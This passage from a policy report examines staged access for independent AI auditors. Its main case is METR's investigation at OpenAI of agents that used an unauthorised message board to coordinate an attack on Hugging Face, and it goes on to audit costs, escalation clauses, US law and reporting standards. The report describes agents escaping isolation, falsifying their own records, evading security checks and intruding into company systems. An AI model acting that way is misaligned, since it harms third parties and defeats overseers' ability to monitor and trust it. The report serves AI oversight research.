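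A staged audit also has to fit every stage, and the developer's preparations between them, into the same period.

### Three visits to OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what it takes in practice to widen an auditor's access in stages. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated on an unauthorised message board in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done and why.

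On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Message-board entries | Permitted tokens a minute |
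|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million |

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts it had selected, along with part of the message board. The investigators asked for more to form their own picture of the incident, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of messages. The messages arrived late on the last day. In their draft of 1 August, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

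OpenAI invited them back to settle those questions. Before the second visit, METR proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to continue with the existing set if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the existing set, saying the broader one would take substantial extra time to assemble.

During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had found the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the attack. To measure what that search had missed, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those.

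Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, since a result of 3 in 15 is compatible with a true share from about 4 to 48 percent. But OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the share of activity in the dataset at roughly 30 percent. On 12 August it sent METR this result and invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set.

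The new set had 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen with a simple search for agents that used the main message board during the incident. It overlapped with the first set, and the two together had about 1,300 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their test on 100 random messages, they linked 99 to an agent in the data, though in six cases they could not find the exact action that produced the message.

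The investigators gained access by showing that the data could not answer the agreed questions. This is the insufficiency trigger described earlier, although no contract had set one, and no step depended on finding a new defect. Their general request on 3 August brought no new transcripts, but they received about a thousand after measuring the gap. This supports the argument that an auditor with evidence can bargain better, but only tentatively, because OpenAI's own inquiry was also advancing and the transcripts may have become easier to collect.

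### Why the query rate mattered

The investigators sent most of their queries to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model they used to read the transcripts. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was 5 million, reading all 1,300 once would take 6.5 billion tokens. That would take about 2.7 hours at the original limit of 40 million tokens a minute, or about 16 minutes at 400 million.

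The investigators ran twelve such searches over the full set, each for a different kind of behaviour. On the same assumption, all twelve would have taken a little over 3 hours at the final rate but more than 32 hours at the original one, which is most of a two-day visit, so more transcripts would have been of limited use without the higher rate.

OpenAI's product had filters against cybersecurity misuse that at first interfered with the analysis, so the company gave the investigators a version without those filters.

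Once computing was faster, human attention became the main constraint. The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators had no time to read and use much of the output. The investigators also caught serious errors in the agents' work. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself made up about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators.

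### What the wider data changed

On the third visit, the investigators found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed this. The cases they found were small and obvious tests, but they mattered because the inquiry relied on those records.

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. Once they had nearly complete data, they could see who had written and read each message, and so reconstruct how large joint projects had developed. They also learned that a term they had mistaken for a phase of one project was the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

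The fuller set made the report more reliable within its scope, but each expansion only added evidence on the same seven questions. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The agreed dates also excluded earlier incidents, which went back to May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

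The investigators also had no access to the main model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not test what it would do in other circumstances.

### A good precedent or the company's terms

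METR's report calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. It credits OpenAI with bringing in outsiders while its own inquiry was still underway, sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions openly. Platformer adds that OpenAI had no obligation to make this much detail public.

Critics focus on who set the investigation's limits. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the team was far too small and its scope too narrow. Another argued that the report was not independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR needs the company's goodwill for future access. That commenter wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI had let the investigators return twice when their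 data proved inadequate.

US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, asking whether OpenAI had refused the investigators any information and why it had provided data for only a limited period. He noted that other researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left on an abandoned German website. The posts had accumulated over weeks, so an inquiry into a few days in July was likely to miss much of that activity.

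Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR's report starts the formal scope on 26 June but says virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the practical difference is small.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, also makes the comparison with other industries. In the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also protect their intellectual property, AI companies can provide it too. Goyal and colleagues describe the METR exercise as the only external investigation of the incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm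 CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Because these advisers worked for OpenAI, their work is a different kind of check from an external investigation.

Both readings fit the facts because they use different comparisons. The exercise gave the public much better evidence than a report by OpenAI alone would have, but unlike an accident investigation, it left out the questions most likely to embarrass the company. METR acknowledges that, while drafting, it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

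### What a root-cause investigation would need

METR had published what access it considered adequate shortly before the first visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that outside researchers trace misbehaviour back to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

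| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Queries to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | Nearly all relevant transcripts for the agreed dates |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
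| Ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |

The missing items are also among the most expensive. An ablation test requires retraining a model without the suspect data, perhaps several times, and probably only the developer has the hardware and code to do it. Searching the training data costs less and could show which ablations are worth running.

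### When coming back costs more

The investigators repeated a good deal of work over the three visits. They sent OpenAI six versions of their report and received four rounds of comments. On the second visit they built a method for dating the agents' actions, and on the third they substantially revised it. They based all of their charts and most of their final analysis on the full set of transcripts, and this replaced much of their earlier work.

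A simple calculation shows when such repetition cancels the savings from starting small. Let Q be the cost of the first stage and D the cost of one deep audit that includes the same tests. Let R be the cost of the set-up and analysis that the parties must repeat if the auditor returns. If a share p of audits goes on to the second stage, the average staged audit costs:

Q + p × (D − Q + R)

This is less than D only if p is below (D − Q) / (D − Q + R). Suppose the first stage costs $30,000 and a single deep audit costs $100,000.

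| Cost of repeated work | Staging is cheaper if the share of audits that escalate is below |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 88% |
| $30,000 | 70% |
| $70,000 | 50% |

If the parties repeat no work, staging can never cost more than deep access from the start. With $30,000 of repeated work, the average cost depends heavily on the trigger. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, about 78 went on to a deep audit after queries, so the average would be about $38,000 per model. In the example of 100 models under an insufficiency trigger, about 95 went further, so the average would be $125,000, a quarter more than giving the auditor deep access to every model from the start.

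The calculation leaves out the harm from defects that a staged audit misses, which would lower the break-even point, and the security risk of deep access, which would raise it.

An investigation that begins with a small sample chosen by the company is very likely to escalate, because the auditor cannot check what the sample omits. If METR could have done the same work in one four-day visit, the three investigators would have spent 12 person-days on site instead of 18. Four days is only a guess, and OpenAI might not have had the full data ready on 29 July. But the search that produced the final set was simple, so agreeing at the outset on how to select transcripts might have avoided a visit.

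The six days on site were spread over 19 calendar days. After an incident, a wait that long mainly delays the report, but before a release it would either delay the model or push the last stage past the launch.

Developers and auditors can make return visits easier. The developer can keep the auditor's account, tools and intermediate results in place between stages, and assign the same staff to help. It can also explain on the first day how it selected any data it provides. The investigators at OpenAI learned this only on their second visit.

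## Who decides that more access is warranted

The investigators at OpenAI could measure how much their data left out, but OpenAI decided whether to give them more data. Someone has to make that decision in every staged audit, and everyone who could make it has some reason to decide wrongly.

Let p be the chance that deeper access reveals a serious defect, B the value in dollars of that discovery to everyone the defect could harm, and C the cost in dollars of the added security risk, staff time and delay. A request for deeper access is justified if p × B is greater than C. If B is $100 million and C is $1 million, the auditor should get access whenever p is above 1 percent.

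The developer pays most of C but may bear only a small part of the harm. If it bears a tenth of the harm, finding the defect is worth $10 million to it, and it will refuse more access unless p is above 10 percent. An auditor who cares about the whole harm but pays a tenth of the cost will ask for more access whenever p is above 0.1 percent. With these invented numbers, letting the developer decide alone blocks justified requests where p is between 1 and 10 percent, while letting the auditor decide alone grants unjustified ones where p is between 0.1 and 1 percent.

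| Decider | Who can block a justified request | Who can push through an unjustified one | How fast a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Nobody, unless the developer agrees | At once, with no appeal |
| Auditor | Nobody, unless the developer breaks the contract | The auditor | At once on paper, but a developer that resists can force a lawsuit |
| Regulator | The regulator, or a court | The regulator, or an auditor who persuades it | Weeks or months, unless the law sets a deadline |
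| Neutral panel | A majority of the panel | An auditor who persuades a majority | Days, if the members are ready beforehand |
| Rule agreed in advance | Whoever drafted the trigger too narrowly | An auditor who can engineer the trigger | The same day, if the result is clear |

A regulator has less to gain from either mistake, but it can be too powerful or too slow. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 US Senate bill that would require developers to give a federal testing programme whatever it asked for, including training data and weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill would give developers little protection against excessive requests.

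A proposed framework that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises has the opposite weakness. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. However, the Institute thinks government assessors could be faster than a private assessment industry built from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers.

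A neutral panel, like the one in the earlier hacking example, can reach a decision within days if both sides appoint its members before testing starts. If they wait for a dispute, either side can stall by objecting to proposed members. It is faster still to agree in advance on a rule that widens access when a result meets a set threshold, and the parties write that rule before they know whom it will favour. But nobody can foresee every reason for wanting more access, and the parties can still disagree about whether a result meets the threshold. It works best to use both, applying the rule to ordinary requests and sending the rest to the panel.

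### Company consent in late 2026

At the end of 2026, an outside auditor of a leading model still depended largely on the developer's consent for access, whatever powers the EU AI Act gave public authorities. The developer's control also went well beyond how much the auditor could see.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". The companies worried that people working on their premises would carry trade secrets to rivals.

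One proposal in the talks was for company employees to watch embedded teams work. This might deter theft, but it would also show the company what the evaluators suspect, and company staff may be less frank with evaluators when a colleague is in the room. Another proposal was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would close the gap that cooling-off periods leave. But there are so few qualified organisations that it could leave some companies without an experienced evaluator, and nobody would be able to compare practices across companies.

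A person with knowledge of past dealings also told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Publication rights therefore affect access, because a company that can remove a refusal from the report has little to lose by refusing. Companies also choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that presses hard. The signatories of the September 2026 letter asked for protection against this kind of pressure, but the letter doesn't oblige companies to provide it.

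An industry body might eventually set common terms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees US brokers. The companies reportedly wanted federal oversight at first, then planned to go ahead without it (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

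The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) gives the most detail on the plans, which include a launch by early 2027. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn the companies' voluntary promises into standards, and set qualifications for auditors. A working group was also discussing whether the body should test models itself. None of these aims would give auditors a right of access or a way to settle disputes about it. Qualification rules could even strengthen the companies' position if a body they control decides who counts as an auditor.

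### What US law gives an auditor

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they use third parties to assess it. For each new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an audit, so a developer could presumably meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that no evaluator took part.

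New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois is therefore the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

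The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says the signed law gives the auditor access to all necessary materials. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

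The US Congress is considering a stronger measure, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI backs it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its introduction and referral to two House committees on 23 July, with no later action as of early September. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor.

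| Law or bill | Outside audit | What the auditor can demand |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not required | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly, from 2028, on compliance with the law's framework duties | Materials necessary for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Yearly, on compliance with the developer's own framework | Timely access to reasonably necessary materials, records, staff and systems |
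| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months, on whether the developer controls its risks adequately | The same, on request and unredacted |

A "very large" developer is one that in the past three years took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. It would have to hire an independent verification organisation, an auditor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

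None of these texts provides for graduated access. The FRONTIER Act grades developers by size, and its triggers lead to more assessment, not deeper access. For example, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. A licensed auditor who finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds would have seven days to report it.

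Either the Illinois law or the bill could still allow a staged audit, because what is necessary can grow as an audit goes on. That standard works like an insufficiency trigger, though without the EU annex's requirement to exhaust other means first. But the access clauses in the bill and the engrossed Illinois text don't mention weights or training data, or specify who decides what is necessary. A developer could argue that an auditor who is checking compliance with a written policy needs only documents and interviews. That argument would be weaker against a licensed auditor under the FRONTIER Act, who has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The sponsors describe broader rights for that auditor than the text provides. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) refers to access "at any time", while the bill provides "timely access upon request"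 to what is reasonably necessary.

If a very large developer refused access, the auditor could refer the matter to the US attorney general, who could sue for an injunction and up to $1 million per violation per day. If a court treated a 30-day refusal as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $30 million, or 0.3 percent of the AI spending that brings a developer into this class. The injunction is the bigger threat, but the bill sets no deadline for an access dispute. It does require the Under Secretary to review redactions within 30 days of a request, which is longer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

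Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the state's law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper adds that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. A developer might therefore redact an auditor's complaint about access, and no official would have an explicit right to read it. The FRONTIER Act would close that gap for very large developers. Their auditors would have to describe any material limit on their access, and federal officials could request the unredacted reports. The act would also bar states from imposing new duties of this kind, and the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law it targets.

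### A workable escalation clause

Until a law settles these disputes, the audit contract has to. For an audit of 20 business days before release, a clause could read roughly as follows:

1. Before testing starts, the parties list each trigger, the access it opens and the question that access is meant to answer. They also appoint a panel of three.
2. When the auditor reports that a result has met a trigger, the developer has two business days to open the access, offer a substitute or refuse. Silence counts as agreement.
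3. A refusal must give specific reasons and explain why a safer arrangement, such as supervised work on the developer's servers, would not solve the problem.
4. The auditor has one business day to appeal, and the panel has three to decide. If the panel misses its deadline, the auditor gets supervised access. The panel cannot order the developer to hand over a copy of the weights or data.
5. The published report lists every trigger met, every request and every refusal. The developer may redact secrets from its reasons, but not the fact that it refused.

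A dispute would last at most six business days. If the query stage took eight days, the auditor would have six days left for the deeper tests. That is tight, but a 30-day review would leave no time for them.

Several of these terms adapt rules that legislators wrote for other purposes. The written triggers resemble the events that call for extra assessments in the bill before the US House of Representatives. That bill is also a source for describing limits on access in the report. Giving reasons for a refusal extends a rule in the bill and both state laws that developers must justify what they redact. The appeal is modelled on the bill's review of redactions. The option to offer a substitute comes from Goyal and colleagues, who suggest that a company unwilling to open a model's internals could negotiate by providing more data or computing power.

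The other terms rest on argument, not on a source. The deadlines are short to fit the length of the audit, and silence counts in the auditor's favour because the developer has an interest in delay. This reverses the default in the framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, where a missed deadline favours the developer. A developer can't take back what an auditor has learned, so a default in the auditor's favour is reasonable only if it stops short of giving the auditor a copy of the model. The ban on redacting refusals follows from the talks that Reuters reported, because a secret refusal puts no pressure on anyone.

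A developer could still break the contract, but putting the clause in the published framework that California and Illinois require would make that harder. Both states require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so on a plain reading a developer that promised escalation there would have to deliver it. Under the Illinois text, a developer can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

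The clause also gives an auditor only information, so one who wins an appeal and finds a defect would still need someone else to stop the release. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants mandatory repairs, ways to alert outsiders to failed checks, and a clear division of responsibilities.

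### Would auditors game the triggers?

A developer may object that an auditor who wants deeper access will find a way to meet the trigger. If the auditor runs 100 comparisons at the 5 percent level, about five will meet it by chance, as in the hospital example, and the auditor needs only one. The auditor could also choose questions on which the model is known to be erratic.

The contract can require the auditor to repeat any triggering result on new questions, which the panel draws at random from a larger pool. If the repeat uses the same 5 percent level, the expected number of false triggers falls from 5 to 0.25 (100 × 0.05 × 0.05). But a test that detects a real difference 80 percent of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64 percent of the time, so the audit would miss more defects unless the auditor used larger samples. The pool should stay secret from the developer, which could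 otherwise train the model to answer those questions consistently.

An insufficiency trigger, which widens access when the current level is not enough to reach a conclusion, is easier to exploit because an auditor can run a weak test and report that the result was inconclusive. The contract should therefore set a minimum effort, such as 30,000 queries or a list of attack methods to try, before the auditor can claim that queries are not enough. For most backdoors a minimum is pointless, and the parties should agree on deeper access at the start.

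Pay also affects an auditor's incentive to ask for more access. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both forbid developers to make an auditor's pay depend on the results, but an auditor who charges by the day still earns more from a longer audit. A fixed fee discourages requests for more access, since each new stage is unpaid work. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, which is a reason to ask for as much access as possible.

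Overuse is easier to catch than underuse, because the panel sees the evidence for every disputed request, but nobody reviews a request that an auditor decides not to make. Underuse may also be more common as long as evaluators depend on companies for their next invitation. The clause therefore requires the report to list every trigger met, including those the auditor chose not to act on.

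## How an audit report should record the access behind its findings

A contract can require an auditor to list every trigger, request and refusal, but readers also need to know what the auditor could see when it reached each finding. A label such as "grey-box" or "AL2" is the quickest way to tell them, but people often use the same label to mean different things.

### Why a label is not enough

Hurel and colleagues borrowed the three access levels from the January 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, but moved raw chain of thought and at least one other item.

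| Item | January 2026 paper | RUSI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | AL2 |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | AL1 | AL2 |
| Selected activations | AL3 | AL2 |
| Full training data | Not listed; AL3 includes a breakdown of its contents | AL3 |

The last row matters most because Hurel and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of access. If an auditor reports that it searched for a backdoor "with white-box access", a reader can't tell whether the auditor looked at the training data, where someone might have planted one.

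Authors also disagree about which level of access includes fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues for a definition of white-box access that includes the ability to fine-tune the model, but in their own table they count fine-tuning on the auditor's examples as grey-box. They reserve white-box for auditors who can also choose the loss function, the formula that training is meant to minimise.

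Access is sometimes called "grey-box" even when it includes no part of the model itself. In their 2026 paper on AI forensics, Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for an investigator who has a deployed system's logs but can't see the model's internals. Casper and colleagues would probably classify access to those logs as outside-the-box.

Suppose an auditor reports that "grey-box testing" found no sign of a model lying to its users. If the auditor could read a hidden layer, that is fairly good evidence about familiar kinds of lie, since access to a single layer produced most of the improvement in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues. If the auditor had only logs, the result is much weaker evidence about the model. The reader can't tell which access the auditor had.

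Hurel and colleagues want developers, evaluators and policymakers to settle on one set of terms, whether AL1 to AL3 or another. Shared terms would make contracts and laws easier to write. But even an agreed label wouldn't show whether the auditor held a copy of a component or used it on the developer's servers, who chose the data, or what the auditor asked for and didn't get.

### What existing reporting schemes ask for

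*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven gave any information about the auditors' access and resources, and all seven received the lower of two passing scores, given for minimal detail. The paper also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only two called for this information: the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its Code of Practice, and the International AI Safety Report. None of the six AI companies' policies did.

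The sample ends in February 2025, and some later reports record access better. METR's 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, describes METR's access at length and includes a dated timeline.

Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card", a structured statement of an audit's context that can stand alone or form part of a longer report. Under their checklist, the auditor states whether it had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, which documents it received, and whether the developer put any part of the system off limits. The auditor also lists the computing power, time and staff it had, and explains which shortages limited the work.

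An auditor could answer all of these questions without mentioning a trigger, a request for more access or the order in which its access widened. The answers also cover the audit as a whole. An auditor that started with queries and ended with the weights would truthfully report white-box access, and a reader might assume that every finding depended on it.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. Its summary checklist includes the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities and the number of runs. It doesn't include the tester's level of access, perhaps because the standard is mainly for developers reporting on their own models.

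The checklist has no item on escalation either, but in two related items McCaslin and colleagues ask which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the testers registered in advance the conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong. A trigger for escalation is a similar commitment, and an auditor who already reports these thresholds could easily add it.

Public testing bodies have also begun to agree on practice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the EU, the UK and the US, and AISI expects agreement among them to make evaluations easier to compare.

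Evaluators who follow the guidance record the model version, the provider, the version of their test code and all relevant settings. They also state whether safeguards were on and why, and describe any attempt to bypass them. The provider matters because the same model can produce different results at two companies if they set different limits on prompt length or if one stores the model's weights less precisely.

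The guidance covers automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model can do. The network left out attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. Auditors tend to need deeper access for those kinds of test. The advice on recording also doesn't cover which internals an evaluator saw or whether its access changed during the evaluation.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the Canadian industry department's website, recommends that evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, its methods, the model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest. The list doesn't include the evaluator's own access, though a careful evaluator might mention it among the limits.

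AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, covers access in terms of whether it was "sufficient" for the question being evaluated. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard recommends that evaluators receive, where relevant, the system prompt, information about training, the developer's existing test results and known vulnerabilities. If an evaluator reports only that it met the standard, readers learn that it judged its access sufficient, but they would need a list of what it received to check that judgment.

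These schemes mostly treat access as a fixed condition of the test. That was reasonable when nearly every outside evaluator had only API access, but it doesn't suit an audit whose access changes from week to week.

### Two tools from financial auditing

Financial auditors have long had to tell readers how far to trust a conclusion and what they could not check. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose rules accountants in many countries follow, has a standard for each disclosure.

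ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than past financial results, recognises two levels of assurance. To give reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. This means that any remaining errors are too small to affect a reader's decisions. Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance, but not a guarantee.

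To give limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. It words its conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to its attention that causes it to believe the statement is materially wrong. The work must still be meaningful, which under the standard means raising the reader's confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

Like the AI Assurance Levels, these two levels rank confidence rather than access. An auditor with queries alone could give reasonable assurance that a lending model treats men and women alike on a defined set of applications. An auditor with the weights might manage only limited assurance that the model has no backdoor, and a clean result from ordinary prompts probably wouldn't justify even that. (AAL-1 also bears the name "limited assurance", so a report should specify which meaning it intends.)

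ISAE 3000 also requires suitable criteria for judging the statement. "The gap is below 2 percentage points" includes a criterion, unlike "the model is safe". An auditor without such criteria can still describe its tests and results, but it shouldn't use the standard's wording for either limited or reasonable assurance.

The other standard, ISA 705, tells auditors of financial statements how to depart from a clean opinion. The form of the opinion depends on whether the auditor found an error or was unable to get enough evidence, and on whether the effect is "pervasive". Roughly, an effect is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, or if the items involved make up a substantial part of the statements.

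| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found errors | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and errors may exist | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the financial statements "except for" the matter the opinion describes. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the statements are wrong as a whole. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion and explains why.

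ISA 705 also covers clients who restrict an audit after it has begun. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee the company, usually its board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If the auditor finds none and the possible effects are pervasive, it resigns where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

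Under the standard, a refusal doesn't limit the scope of an audit if another procedure supplies enough evidence. AI auditors should adopt this rule. Otherwise, an auditor could present every refusal to share the weights as a defect in the audit, even when the weights were irrelevant to the claim. Auditors should still record the refusal, but it should weaken the conclusion only if they needed what was withheld.

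One rule of ISA 705 is a poor fit for AI audits. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion or a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole generally can't also give a clean opinion on one part of them, since readers might take the part for the whole. The figures in a set of accounts depend on one another, but an AI auditor has good reason to give a separate conclusion on each claim, because claims about a fairness gap and about training data can be true or false independently. Readers could still be misled if the developer quotes a clean conclusion and leaves out a disclaimer. To make that harder, the auditor can put all its conclusions in one table and bar the developer by contract from quoting them separately.

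### The record, field by field

None of the schemes above covers a staged audit, but together they include most of the fields a record needs. They lack fields for how access widened.

| Field | An entry of little use | An entry a reader can use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "The latest version" | The checkpoint's name and date, its provider and settings, and how the auditor compared it with the model on sale |
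| Components | "Grey-box access" | Activations from two layers; used on the developer's servers, no copy held |
| Safeguards | "Standard configuration" | Output filter off; refusal training left in place |
| Queries | "Extensive testing" | 12,000 prompts, with three answers to each |
| Time | "Before release" | Nine working days of access for two auditors |
| Selection of data | "Reviewed transcripts" | 300 of 9,000 transcripts, which the developer chose by keyword |
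| Triggers | "None reported" | Each trigger in the contract, whether a result met it, and when |
| Requests | "The developer cooperated fully" | Each request, the answer, the date, the reason and any substitute |
| Redactions | "Some details omitted" | What kind of detail, who removed it, and whether a conclusion depends on it |

For each component, the auditor should record whether it saw the component, used it, held a copy of it, or only heard about it from the developer. If it held a copy, it should also record the date it deleted the copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend that contracts require evaluators to destroy the data they receive, and a dated entry would show that they had.

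The entry on safeguards can change what a result means, as it would for the two chatbots that scored the same only while their filters were on.

The auditor should list the triggers that no result met, as well as those that opened further access. Suppose an audit stopped after the query stage. A reader can judge whether stopping was sensible if the report lists the contract's four triggers and shows how far each result fell below its threshold. If the contract contained no triggers, the audit stopped because the contract provided no way to open further access. If the auditor chose not to act on a trigger, it should explain why.

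An audit report should record the access behind each finding separately. A staged audit produces findings under different conditions, so a single record for the whole report would be misleading. Even the model may change between stages, if the developer supplies a new checkpoint while the auditor waits for deeper access. A query result from the first week would then describe a different checkpoint from the one the auditor has in the third week.

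METR partly followed this practice at OpenAI. The investigators didn't repeat every experiment after they received the fuller set of about 1,300 transcripts. They tried to mark the older results in footnotes and warned that these results might omit relevant events. For example, the cases they describe in which agents evaded security checks come from a search of the earlier set of about 285 transcripts. A reader who assumed that they had searched all 1,300 would overestimate how thoroughly they had looked for evasion.

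### One audit with three conclusions

Suppose an insurer buys a model that reads claims for water damage and recommends whether to pay them. The developer makes three statements about the model:

- It recommends paying men and women at rates within 2 percentage points of each other when their claims are otherwise identical.
- It makes the same recommendations in a test as in ordinary use.
- Its training data contained no files from this insurer's customers.

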